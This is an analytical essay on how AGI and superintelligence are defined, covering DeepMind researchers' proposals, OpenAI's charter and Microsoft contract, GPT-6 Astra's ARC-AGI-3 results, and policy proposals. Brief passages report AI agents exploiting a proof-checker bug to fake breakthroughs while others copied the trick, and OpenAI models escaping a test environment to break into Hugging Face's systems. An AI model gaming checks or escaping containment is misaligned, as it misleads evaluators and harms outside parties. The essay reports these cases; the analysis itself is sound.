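Genewein and colleagues suggest several tests that need few or no people, including contests between AI systems, problems that one AI sets for another, and tests of how well a system compresses data. These could rank machines far above the human level, but they would not show where a group of 10,000 experts would rank, so they could not confirm that a machine had met this definition.

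Automatic grading is also vulnerable to cheating. Genewein and colleagues describe a case study in which a group of AI agents tried to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found that a bug in the proof checker let it replace a problem with a trivial one. Others quickly copied the trick and used it on unsolved problems, although some agents reported the cheating and eventually organised a boycott. An evaluator who looked only at the checker's results would have mistaken the cheating for a series of breakthroughs.

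### What such a system might be like

Like Yudkowsky in 2002, Genewein and colleagues list advantages that digital minds have over biological ones. An AI can run on any sufficiently powerful computer, and its operators can pause it, speed it up, back it up, move it to better hardware, or copy it along with everything it has learned. Even current systems take in information and hold it in working memory on a scale no person can match. All these advantages grow as computing power increases.

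Copying probably matters most for a machine that must outperform a whole research field. One study estimated that keeping up the historical rate of improvement in computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Training that many people takes years, but Genewein and colleagues think a developer could run about 20 times as many artificial researchers within hours by taking computers off other work, or within weeks by installing new ones. They add that a company of AIs would need fewer layers of management because its AI chief executive could, fairly literally, talk to every employee.

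They discuss four routes from AGI to ASI, which would lead to rather different machines.

| Route | What the ASI might be like | What might limit it |
|---|---|---|
| More computing power, data and larger models | A bigger and better-trained relative of present systems | Money, energy and good training data could run short |
| A new approach to building AI | Hard to say in advance, though it might learn from far less data | There is no trend from which to predict a breakthrough |
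| Groups of AGIs | An organisation that is superhuman even though none of its members is a genius | Coordination takes effort, and similar members may add little |
| Recursive self-improvement | A system whose code, training data or division of labour earlier AIs improved | Experiments and chip-making take time, and tests of progress may not keep up |

Alexander Lerchner, one of the paper's authors, argues that an AI trained on human concepts may be unable to form new ones from raw experience. Genewein and colleagues illustrate this "abstraction barrier" with a model trained only on science from before Newton, which they think would be very unlikely to arrive at general relativity. If the barrier is real, a large collective of AIs might be fast, tireless and well informed but limited to recombining existing ideas. They think such a collective could still be an ASI. That seems doubtful for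 problems that require a new concept, because 10,000 experts working for ten years might find one.

They also stress that an ASI would not be all-knowing or all-powerful. It could not play provably perfect chess, for instance, because the number of possible games is too large to search. But such limits are a poor guide to what it could do in practice, since existing programs play superb chess without searching every game. Genewein and colleagues therefore say that nobody can yet tell whether an ASI could cure all diseases or make fusion power work.

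### Planning on a continuum

Under the Legg-Hutter measure, intelligence rises continuously from simple agents to AIXI. Genewein and colleagues conclude that they don't need to say exactly where AGI ends and ASI begins, as long as the two are far apart. Leaving the boundary open is reasonable in a survey of possible routes. Genewein's (2026) essay for the DeepMind Institute, *What comes after AGI?*, also begins with the continuum of general intelligence before turning to the four routes.

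Thinking of human-level AI as one point on a line also helps with forecasting, because it makes a planner less likely to treat that level as the endpoint. Like Yudkowsky, Genewein and colleagues think it implausible that progress would stall at exactly the human level, though they acknowledge that the abstraction barrier gives some support to a stall near it. With low confidence, they expect AI either to level off before AGI or to move fairly smoothly from AGI to a weak form of ASI. On their view, a government should prepare for a series of large changes rather than a single one on the day someone announces AGI.

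A project plan, however, has to specify the points at which people will act. Blood alcohol is also a continuum, but driving laws set a limit because police officers have to decide whether to let a driver go. The limit works because officers have a device that measures blood alcohol. Developers have no such device for the Legg-Hutter score, so they could not carry out a plan to add safeguards at a certain score.

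Even if developers knew a system's score, they could not tell from it which safeguards the system needs. Genewein and colleagues note that agents with similar scores may have very different abilities, just as systems at the same DeepMind level may differ.

The widest gap in the definitions is between AGI and ASI. Genewein and colleagues mention a system that performs at the level of a human expert, but no higher, across a broad set of tasks. They say this would arguably be a form of superintelligence, presumably because no person is an expert in everything. They place it between AGI and ASI without naming it, since their purposes did not require a finer division. But a company could run 23,000 copies of that system, each as good as a specialist in law, chemistry and programming, and still truthfully say it had not built an ASI. If the company had promised to bring in outside inspectors "before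 ASI", it would not yet have to do so.

Such a promise would be more useful if it included several intermediate results that evaluators can observe. The first might be a system that matches ten experts on a month-long project, and the next a system that matches a hundred experts on a year-long one. The second comparison would require a hundred person-years of human work, which is a thousandth of the work in the smallest version of the ASI bar, and a large company could pay the human experts.

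## OpenAI's definition of AGI: the charter, the Microsoft contract and GPT-6 Astra

In its charter of April 2018, OpenAI uses "AGI" for "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The company needed a definition because it has made two commitments that depended on someone recognising AGI. It promised to help any suitable rival that came close to AGI first, and it signed a contract under which Microsoft would lose valuable rights once OpenAI achieved AGI.

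Like Nilsson's employment test, OpenAI's definition compares machines with people at work. Nilsson's test measures the fraction of jobs that machines can do, which can rise year by year, but OpenAI's definition sets a single threshold that its systems have either reached or not.

### What the charter's wording leaves open

"Highly autonomous" in the charter could describe what a system is able to do alone or what its users let it do. A system might be able to run a company's accounts for a month without help, even if the company insists on approving every payment. The charter also sets no minimum time that a system must work alone and no limit on how often people can intervene, so it is unclear whether an assistant that asks one question an hour would qualify.

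Read literally, "outperform humans" excludes a machine that is exactly as good as people at every job, so the charter's target is above human-equivalence. How far above depends on whether the machine is compared with the typical worker in each occupation, the best worker or a whole team, which OpenAI doesn't specify. OpenAI also doesn't mention cost or explain how to judge a machine that works faster than people but makes more mistakes.

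"Most economically valuable work" doesn't specify how to measure work. If desk work accounted for 40% of working hours and 60% of pay, software that outperformed people at every desk job would be an AGI measured by pay but not by hours. Measuring by pay is also a problem because work loses value when machines can do it cheaply. If the price of desk work fell by half while pay for other work stayed the same, desk work's share of pay would drop from 60% to about 43%, and the same software would no longer be an AGI.

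The charter makes no exception for physical work. Fortune (2025) paraphrases its definition as the ability to do most economically valuable cognitive tasks at least as well as a human. This leaves out physical jobs and requires AI only to match people, whereas the charter requires it to outperform them. Someone who read only the paraphrase would expect AGI sooner than someone who read the charter.

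OpenAI's descriptions of AGI vary too. In *The OpenAI Mission*, two of its founders, Brockman and Sutskever, wrote of "automated systems" instead of highly autonomous ones. "Automated" is a broader term that covers even a dishwasher. When OpenAI announced Microsoft's investment in 2019, it described an AGI as a system that could master fields of study to the level of a world expert, and more fields than any one person could. A later page, OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI*, uses the phrase "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans".

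Some machines would meet one of these descriptions but not the other. A system that outperformed typical workers at most jobs without reaching world-expert level in any field would meet the charter's definition but not the 2019 description. A system that gave brilliant scientific advice but acted only when asked a question might meet only the 2019 description.

### The promise to stop competing

OpenAI worried in its charter that the last stage of AGI development could become a race without time for adequate safety precautions. It therefore promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. It said it would work out the details case by case, but that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

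The trigger is a forecast about AGI, so any ambiguity in the definition of AGI also applies to the trigger. Suppose a rival has a 70% chance of building software within two years that beats people at most office work, and a 5% chance of building machines that beat them at most work of every kind. OpenAI would have to stop competing if beating people at most office work counts as "most economically valuable work", but not if the phrase covers every kind of work. OpenAI would also choose between these readings itself, with its business at stake. The promise could still bind the company in a clear case, such as a rival that was already replacing workers in nearly every occupation, but by then OpenAI's assistance might come too late to help much.

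In April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive published *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which repeats the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity but neither defines AGI nor includes the charter's promise to assist a rival. Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This is a looser undertaking than the charter's because it doesn't specify what would trigger it. Altman doesn't mention the charter, so it is unclear whether the earlier promise still stands.

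### What AGI would have cost Microsoft

Microsoft's 2019 investment gave it a licence to sell some of OpenAI's "pre-AGI technologies". According to *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026), Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would end if OpenAI achieved AGI.

The 36-page contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's court case against Altman. TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) quotes its definition, which matches the charter's except that it uses the singular, "a highly autonomous system". The charter's plural could cover a collection of specialised systems that together do most work, while the contract seems to require a single system that does all of that work.

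Before October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide whether it had reached AGI, according to Fortune. It had a financial reason to declare AGI early, and Microsoft, which had invested more than $13 billion, reportedly worried that it would.

A 2023 agreement reportedly added a financial condition. Willison quotes a summary of a report by the news site The Information, which said that AGI would be achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this as an addition to the charter-like definition, not a replacement. The threshold concerns profit, not revenue. OpenAI was losing money at the time and did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

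Profit is a poor measure of intelligence, because a narrow program could earn $100 billion if it sold well enough, and a general system would earn nothing if its owner gave it away. The condition makes more sense as a commercial term, since it would have let Microsoft keep its rights until OpenAI could pay what it owed. A Microsoft board memo from January 2023, which California Insider reports from the Musk trial, supports this reading. It puts Microsoft's target return at $92 billion, close to the reported threshold. That target was due to grow by 20% a year from 2025, which would more than double it in four years. If the threshold followed what investors were owed, AGI would have become harder to reach every year, even if the abilities of machines and workers stayed the same.

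In October 2025 the companies agreed that OpenAI would still declare AGI, but that an independent panel of experts would then have to verify the declaration (OpenAI, 2025). The outcome mattered less than before, because Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products either way. Six months later, Microsoft (2026) announced new terms.

| Subject | Effect of verified AGI under the October 2025 terms | April 2026 terms |
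|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's payments of a share of its revenue | They stop | They continue through 2030, up to a total cap, whatever OpenAI's technology can do |
| Exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology | Exclusivity ends | Exclusivity has ended |
| Rights to models and products | They continue through 2032, including for models built after AGI | They continue through 2032 |
| Rights to confidential research methods | They end, as they would in 2030 anyway | The announcement gives no new term |

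The panel never judged a case. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* pointed out that the companies had not said who would sit on it, what criteria it would use or what AGI meant. In February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI jointly said that the contractual definition and process were unchanged. Two months later they announced that OpenAI's payments would be "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison interpreted this as the end of the AGI clause, and The Decoder also reported that the clause was gone.

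The new terms consist of dates and sums of money, which an accountant can check. Microsoft said they would make the partnership more predictable. The change doesn't prove that the companies found the definition unworkable, because they were also renegotiating much else, including where OpenAI could sell its products. But both companies had good lawyers and billions of dollars at stake, and they chose to stop tying their contract to AGI after nearly seven years.

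### What ARC-AGI-3 measures

OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. One of the results it promoted was on ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple turn-based games designed by the ARC Prize Foundation. A player receives no instructions and has to explore, work out the goal, learn the rules and plan a series of moves. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. The games require only very basic prior knowledge, so a model cannot do well just by remembering facts.

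According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the benchmark measures whether a player finishes and how many actions they need. The foundation tested about 500 members of the public, whom it did not select for puzzle skill. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it, so "human level" here means the level of a typical successful player, which may be above that of a typical person.

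ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". This definition concerns learning, whereas the one in OpenAI's charter concerns performance at work. It also requires "any" skill instead of "most" work. A system that learned slowly but had already trained for most jobs might meet only the charter's definition, while a fast learner that had not yet trained for any job might meet only ARC Prize's.

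ARC Prize designs its benchmarks so that low scores reveal the remaining gap between AI and AGI. A perfect score shows only that AI has closed the gap that benchmark measures. When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it warned that a top score would not be proof of AGI.

### Two scores for one model

Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software that shows the model each stage of the game and passes on its moves. ARC Prize's Standard harness lets the model carry forward any notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations so that earlier work remains available.

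A person in the Standard condition would forget their reasoning after each turn and have to rely on a notepad. In the other condition, they would remember it. ARC Prize ran Astra in both harnesses at six settings for how much reasoning it does:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
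| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The harness affected Astra's score more than the reasoning setting did. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort at "none" than in the Standard harness at maximum. The best Provider Adapter run cost $18,817, compared with $26,098 for the best Standard run.

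The Next Web's headline goes too far, because the same settings had helped an earlier model much less. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported results for GPT-5.6 Sol with retained reasoning and compaction. Sol scored 7.8% in the Standard harness, and tripling that gives about 23%, far below 99.9%. The comparison is rough because, according to Agentpedia, OpenAI measured the tripling on the public games, while Astra's headline scores come from games that ARC Prize keeps semi-private. But Strands Agents, which makes software for running AI agents, says its own harness raised Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 to 99.95%, compared with an official score of 30.16%. If independent testers confirmed that, a good harness would deserve more of the credit than Sol's results suggest.

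OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, says that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3" and lists its score of 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%. A footnote explains that Astra used OpenAI's own harness. The table therefore makes Astra's score look about 13 times Sol's, but in the Standard harness it was about eight times Sol's. That is still a very large improvement, particularly since ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* had put the earlier GPT-5.5 at 0.43%.

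The Standard score is better for comparing models from different companies because every model plays under the same conditions. The Provider Adapter score is probably better for comparing Astra with people, who remember what they were thinking a moment ago. With the Provider Adapter, at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to continue to need fewer actions even after AI could finish the games.

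Astra was less impressive on cost. ARC Prize spent $18,817 on Astra's best run. It paid human participants about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses, so the same money would have paid for about 1,470 human attempts. Anyone whose definition of AGI requires learning "as efficiently as a human" has to specify whether efficiency is measured in actions, money or something else, such as energy.

ARC Prize called the results a major milestone but said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI. It gave two reasons. It had already said that a top score would not be proof of AGI, and the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. Its account of the harnesses contains a third reason, its belief that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the Standard conditions, where Astra scored only 62.7%.

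The foundation is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement. It has always intended to replace each benchmark as AI improves, though critics could accuse it of moving the goalposts. The drawback is that no single benchmark in the series can confirm that a system is an AGI. The series could support such a claim only indirectly, if its designers could no longer find tasks that people learn more efficiently than machines.

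### Whether Astra meets OpenAI's own definition

OpenAI did not officially call Astra an AGI, but its president, Brockman, came close. He told reporters at a briefing that AGI was no longer a contractual trigger and had become more of a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026). He added, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he left users to decide for themselves and ended with "Welcome to the AGI era". Information Age quotes his prediction that in a couple of years people will look back and date the creation of AGI to about this time.

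In August 2025 Altman called AGI "not a super useful term", according to The Decoder, and he and OpenAI's chief scientist later preferred to aim for an automated AI researcher. A few days before Astra's release he called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", according to AInauten's *OpenAI hails 'new era of artificial general intelligence' with Astra model release*.

The charter's definition is still specific enough to show that Brockman would need to compare Astra with human workers across most kinds of valuable work. OpenAI's launch post gives dozens of test results, including 59.3% on a set of computer tasks called Agents' Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of professional work. But the tables compare Astra with other AI models and give no scores for people, so the results cannot show whether Astra outperforms humans. ARC-AGI-3 does have a human baseline, but it tests puzzle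 games, which few people are paid to play.

It is also uncertain whether Astra is autonomous enough to meet the definition. OpenAI says that Astra fills in routine gaps in its instructions but waits for the user's input on consequential decisions. Astra might be able to make those decisions itself, so this matters only if autonomy means working without supervision, which OpenAI has deliberately limited. Physical work is a clearer problem, because current models control robots so poorly that Astra does not meet the definition if such work counts.

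Researchers who considered Astra's status in September disagreed mainly because they meant different things by AGI. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, that AGI arrived with the first large language models. Those models were barely articulate, he argued, but they could do many things that nobody had directly trained them to do. He separates generality from performance, as the DeepMind levels do. Joscha Bach said a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person and have read far less, yet learn and reason better. Today's models, which learn from much of the internet, are far from meeting that description.

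Goertzel, who had used Astra, said that it lacked a creative spark and did nothing he couldn't do himself, though it worked faster. He meant this as a reason to doubt that Astra was an AGI, but under the charter's definition its speed could count as evidence that it was. An employer who gets a report of the same quality in an hour instead of a week might well say that the machine outperformed the person.

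### Whether AGI is a milestone at all

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think it is a mistake to look for the moment when AGI arrives. In a 2025 essay for their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which was a sensible milestone for the Manhattan Project because nobody could doubt that it had exploded and because it immediately affected the war and world politics. They argue that AGI has neither property.

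Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people can identify an AGI only in retrospect, after seeing what it did. People care about AGI because of its expected effects on the world, but a definition has to describe the system itself. A system's properties are only weakly linked to its effects, which also depend on how people use it and what they allow it to do. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine an improved version of o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, that can always find the right web page and can download and run any program. It would be superhuman at chess because it could download a chess engine. It might meet several definitions of AGI and still fail badly at many real tasks, partly because it could not learn new skills from experience.

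Narayanan and Kapoor base their argument about consequences on the history of technology. Electricity, computers and the internet took decades to spread, because companies had to develop products, train workers and reorganise. Even during the Industrial Revolution, economies grew by less than 3% a year on average. They expect people to move to other tasks as AI takes over some. They also doubt that the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage, because the knowledge needed to build it spreads too easily. They say nobody will need to act on a company's declaration that it has built AGI.

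OpenAI's history partly supports them. Under a clause in the Microsoft contract, a declaration of AGI would have had immediate financial consequences, but only because the two companies had agreed to them. After they removed the clause, Brockman could welcome reporters to the AGI era without changing either company's obligations to the other.

But Astra's release also shows that some thresholds call for immediate action. It was the first model OpenAI placed at the "critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning it could potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. OpenAI delayed the release for more safety testing and reserved the strongest abilities for a small group of trusted testers. Unlike AGI, this threshold concerned one kind of ability, and OpenAI tested for it before release. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that the label "AGI" calls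 for no action is therefore better supported than their claim that no capability threshold has particular significance.

Narayanan and Kapoor's historical evidence also applies better to benefits than to harms. A hospital has to reorganise before it gains much from AI, but one attacker with a capable model can act without waiting for the rest of the economy. They would answer that a capable system becomes dangerous only if people give it power, which people can choose not to do. That is true in principle, but in July OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, though nobody had meant to give them that power.

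Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, replies by analogy that a vague destination can guide a traveller well from far away and become ambiguous only on approach. A driver leaving Madrid for "Paris", for instance, knows which road to take for the first thousand kilometres and needs an address only at the edge of the city.

This is a good defence of how researchers used the term early on. In 2018, the goal of AGI distinguished OpenAI from a company trying to build a better chess program or translator, and OpenAI did not need to settle whether "most work" meant most hours or most pay. On this view, today's arguments over whether Astra qualifies are a sign that AI has come close to the goal, not that the goal was always meaningless.

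The analogy works less well if the possible destinations are far apart. Addresses in Paris are within a few kilometres of one another, but the researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2023 gave dates 69 years apart for an even chance of two kinds of human-level AI. If the definitions really differ that much, a planner needs to choose between them long before the first is close to being met. The analogy also doesn't help anyone whose obligations begin when AGI is reached. Microsoft and OpenAI needed a precise definition from the start, because their contract depended on reaching AGI. Irving's point is about whether people can recognise AGI, so it doesn't address the argument about slow consequences.

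### Who should judge the next claim

Companies will probably keep claiming AGI because this can attract customers, staff and investors. In his 2026 framework for judging such claims, Aguilera Briones first scores each definition of AGI on five criteria for how well it could settle a public dispute. He then audits who wrote the definition, who benefits from a particular answer, who certifies the result, whether outsiders can verify it and who may revise the definition. He intends the framework for governments and other institutions that must use definitions they did not write.

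Aguilera Briones does not give contractual triggers a score, but his audit questions suit them. They show how control over OpenAI's target changed:

| Audit question | 2019 contract | October 2025 contract | Brockman's claim, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the definition? | OpenAI, in its charter | The two companies, which did not publish it | Brockman gave no definition |
| Who benefits if the answer is yes? | OpenAI | OpenAI, but less than before | OpenAI, through publicity |
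| Who certifies the result? | OpenAI | OpenAI, then the panel | Each user |
| Can outsiders verify it? | No | Only the panel, whose members were not public | Anyone can try, but there is no agreed test |
| Who may revise the definition? | The two companies | The two companies | Anyone |

Under the 2025 contract, OpenAI could no longer certify its own success, which was an improvement. The contract was also less open, though, because the public could not see which definition the panel would apply. Aguilera Briones points out that a definition is not false merely because its author profits from it. But it is less independent, as a safety standard would be if a company wrote it for its own products.

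He calls the ability to challenge, certify and revise such definitions "definitional sovereignty". A parliament that used "AGI" in a law without defining it would give up that ability, and a company could then decide when the law applied to it.

The framework has not been independently tested, and Aguilera Briones acknowledges that its criteria rest on his own view of what public judgment requires. The audit can expose a conflict of interest, but it does not determine a threshold, and two impartial panels might choose different ones. A government that adopted OpenAI's definition and appointed independent judges would still have to tell them whether to measure work by hours or pay, and whether to include jobs such as roofing.

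## Superintelligence as a company goal and as a term in public policy

By 2025, several companies had made superintelligence their goal, although AGI still had no agreed definition. Campaigners and lawmakers then tried to ban superintelligence, and in September 2026 President Donald Trump ordered US agencies to use the term "superintelligence" for all AI. Some of these groups use the term to mean a machine far more capable than any human, while others also apply it to products already on sale.

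### What three companies want to build

The company Safe Superintelligence describes its aim as "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". Its website doesn't define superintelligence or name any tasks or point of comparison for it. The company plans to increase capabilities as fast as possible while ensuring that "our safety always remains ahead". To check whether safety is ahead, someone would have to measure safety and capability on comparable scales, and the company doesn't propose any.

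Outsiders can usually judge an AI company's progress by the products it sells. Safe Superintelligence intends to avoid product cycles and go straight to its final goal, so outsiders have little to judge it by. Its founders may have a precise private definition of superintelligence, but unless they publish it, nobody else can tell whether they have succeeded.

Mark Zuckerberg described a different goal in Meta's July 2025 letter, *Personal Superintelligence*. He wants everyone to have a superintelligence that "helps you achieve your goals", create things, have adventures, be a better friend and become the person you hope to be. The user therefore chooses the tasks, and Zuckerberg does not specify whose abilities the system must exceed. Meta could ask people whether they achieve more of their goals with the system than without it, but a simple program that reminded them to call their friends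 might pass that test.

"Personal" refers to who directs the AI. Zuckerberg contrasts his plan with those of unnamed companies that he says want to direct superintelligence centrally towards automating all valuable work. Two companies could disagree about who should direct the AI and still build equally capable systems.

Microsoft's goal is "humanist superintelligence". Mustafa Suleyman, its head of AI, writes in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025) that people often see AGI as matching human performance at all tasks, and superintelligence as going far beyond it. But he describes humanist superintelligence as systems that are "problem-oriented and tend towards the domain specific", with limits on their autonomy. It doesn't have to be general, so a collection of very capable specialised programs could qualify. According to Albergotti's *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep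 humans in charge* (2025), Microsoft will put human control ahead of maximum capability.

Suleyman's main example is medical superintelligence, which he expects within a few years. He says it will have "expert level performance at the full range of diagnostics" and be good at planning and prediction in clinics. Expert-level performance is human-level by his own distinction between matching people and going far beyond them.

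The medical goal is still the easiest of the three to check, because it has tasks and a comparator. Suleyman reports that Microsoft's system scored 85% on difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while doctors scored about 20% at most and ordered more expensive tests. He doesn't say which doctors took part or what tools they could use. Results on such difficult cases are also weak evidence of performance on everyday ones, on which doctors presumably do much better. Evaluators could find out whether the system outperforms doctors in ordinary practice by testing both on a random sample of a hospital's patients.

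Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, call AI companies' definitions "political instruments" that direct attention to certain capabilities and help justify the companies' business models. That seems a fair description of these goals. Companies use the words "safe", "personal" and "humanist" to tell the public how they differ from their rivals, but the words don't specify how intelligent the companies' systems will be.

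### A call for prohibition

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which opened for signature in October 2025, calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until the public strongly supports development and scientists broadly agree that it will be done "safely and controllably". More than 71,000 people have signed. They include five Nobel laureates and public figures from the political left and right, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

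The statement itself doesn't define superintelligence, but an introductory note describes the goal of leading companies as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Google DeepMind's standard requires AI to outperform large groups of experts. The note's standard is easier to meet than that if "all humans" means each person individually, but harder if it means everyone working together.

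A ban on "development of superintelligence" would restrict different work depending on whether it applies to a developer's intention or only to the result. If intention matters, Safe Superintelligence would have to close, while a rival could continue identical research by calling its goal a better assistant. If only the result matters, both companies could keep training larger models until one of the models was superintelligent. They would discover this by testing a model they had already built, so the ban would not have prevented its development.

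A prohibition could also cover any work likely to lead to superintelligence. This would avoid both problems, but someone would have to decide what probability counts as likely. A 1% threshold might rule out most large training runs, while a 50% threshold might rule out almost none.

The phrase "essentially all" is also a problem because it would exclude a system that could never store new memories, even if that system far outperformed everyone at programming, chemistry and persuasion. A developer could leave such a gap on purpose and keep improving the other abilities. Microsoft's medical system would also be allowed, because it does only one kind of work.

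The statement also leaves the conditions for ending the prohibition vague, without specifying which scientists must agree, how many of them, or how to measure public support.

These gaps matter less in a petition than they would in a law. The Future of Life Institute says it wants people to know how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. One sentence is enough for that. Fewer people would probably have signed a statement with a precise limit, because people who agree about the danger may disagree about where to set it.

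### From a petition to a bill

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Their summary of the bill defines artificial superintelligence in two ways. One is AI whose abilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to reach that level. The other is AI capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity.

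A machine that only matches people is human-level, so the bill as summarised would ban human-level AI under the name of superintelligence. "A broad range" is also much less than "essentially all", and the summary doesn't specify which humans the machine is compared with. If the comparison is with a typical adult, the leading models of 2026 may already meet the definition.

The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* gives the definition as AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields. A machine that only matched human abilities would be illegal under the summary's wording but legal under this one. Some offenders could face up to 20 years in prison, so developers would need to know which wording applied.

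The bill would also impose a temporary pause on AI systems whose training took at least 10²⁵ computing operations. Running 10,000 chips at 10¹⁵ operations a second each would reach that total in less than 12 days. Until a new federal department was fully staffed and had written safety rules, developers could not train, modify or fine-tune these systems, or deploy any they had not yet released. In early November, both the House and Senate versions were still in committee.

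### Aguirre's combination of three properties

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute doesn't rely on a single scale of intelligence to locate the danger. In his essay Keep the Future Human, he rejects "human-level AI" as too vague and defines AGI by the combination of three properties:

- **Autonomy** is independence of action.
- **Generality** is broad scope and adaptability.
- **Intelligence** is competence at cognitive tasks.

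Aguirre thinks developers must not build systems with high levels of autonomy, generality and intelligence until they can guarantee that the systems are secure. He would let them build "Tool AI", which people can control because it lacks a high level of at least one of the three. A self-driving car, for example, acts on its own but can do little except drive. AlphaFold is superb at its one task but is neither general nor autonomous. A chatbot can be general and intelligent but act only when someone asks it a question.

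In effect, a system falls into the dangerous group only if it scores high on every property, so a developer can stay out of that group by keeping any one of them low. Microsoft's plan would keep two low, since Suleyman wants his systems to be specialised and to have "real restrictions on autonomy".

Aguirre's limit also comes earlier than the one in the petition. In Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, he defines "full" AGI as AI that autonomously does roughly all human intellectual tasks at or above expert level, and superintelligence as AI that outperforms even humanity's combined expertise. Under his limit, a machine that equalled the best expert in every field and acted on its own would already be too dangerous to build, although it would not "significantly outperform all humans".

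The three properties still require a comparison with humans. In an interview reported in TWiT's *Beyond Tool AI*, Aguirre described the intelligence in the combination as matching or exceeding human performance, which again raises the question of which humans. All three properties also vary by degree, and "high" does not specify where a developer should stop.

Autonomy is particularly easy to add after a model's release. A user can write a short program that feeds a chatbot's answers back to it as new instructions, and the unchanged model may then work for hours without further help. A rule based on autonomy would therefore have to cover what users can easily make a model do, as Sanders and Casar try to do with their clause about modification.

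The combination also leaves out some dangerous machines. A narrow program that designed pathogens could do enormous harm, so governments would need a separate rule for it.

Aguirre doesn't expect the definition to be enough on its own. He also proposes that governments track the computing power developers use, set hard limits on it, and make developers of highly autonomous, general and capable systems strictly liable for harm. The limits would apply before anyone could tell what a system could do. Liability would depend on the three properties, but a court could assess them after the harm, using the system and the damage it caused as evidence.

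### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* lists the company signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI. Neither Microsoft nor Safe Superintelligence signed it.

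The companies agreed to four layers of control:

1. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also makes sure that the models do not hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
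4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the process and receives reports from the internal teams and the outside evaluators.

The accord is voluntary but allows for these steps to become law later. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify a single testing method. The companies will meet regularly to develop standards.

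The term "Super Intelligence" has almost no practical role in the accord beyond its title. The commitments apply to companies that train and deploy "frontier models". The four layers set no level of intelligence at which development must stop, so a company could follow every step and still build the machine that the petition's signatories want to prohibit.

The accord can still be useful, because an auditor can test whether a model helps with cyberattacks without deciding whether it is superintelligent. The promises are voluntary, but *What's In A Name?* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, says that regulators might take action against a signatory that breaks them, and that the four layers might come to shape what courts and customers expect of other companies.

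### An order to rename AI

Trump signed Executive Order 14434 on the same day. It requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" on websites and in letters, reports and other non-statutory documents. A week earlier he had told the United Nations that the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'*.

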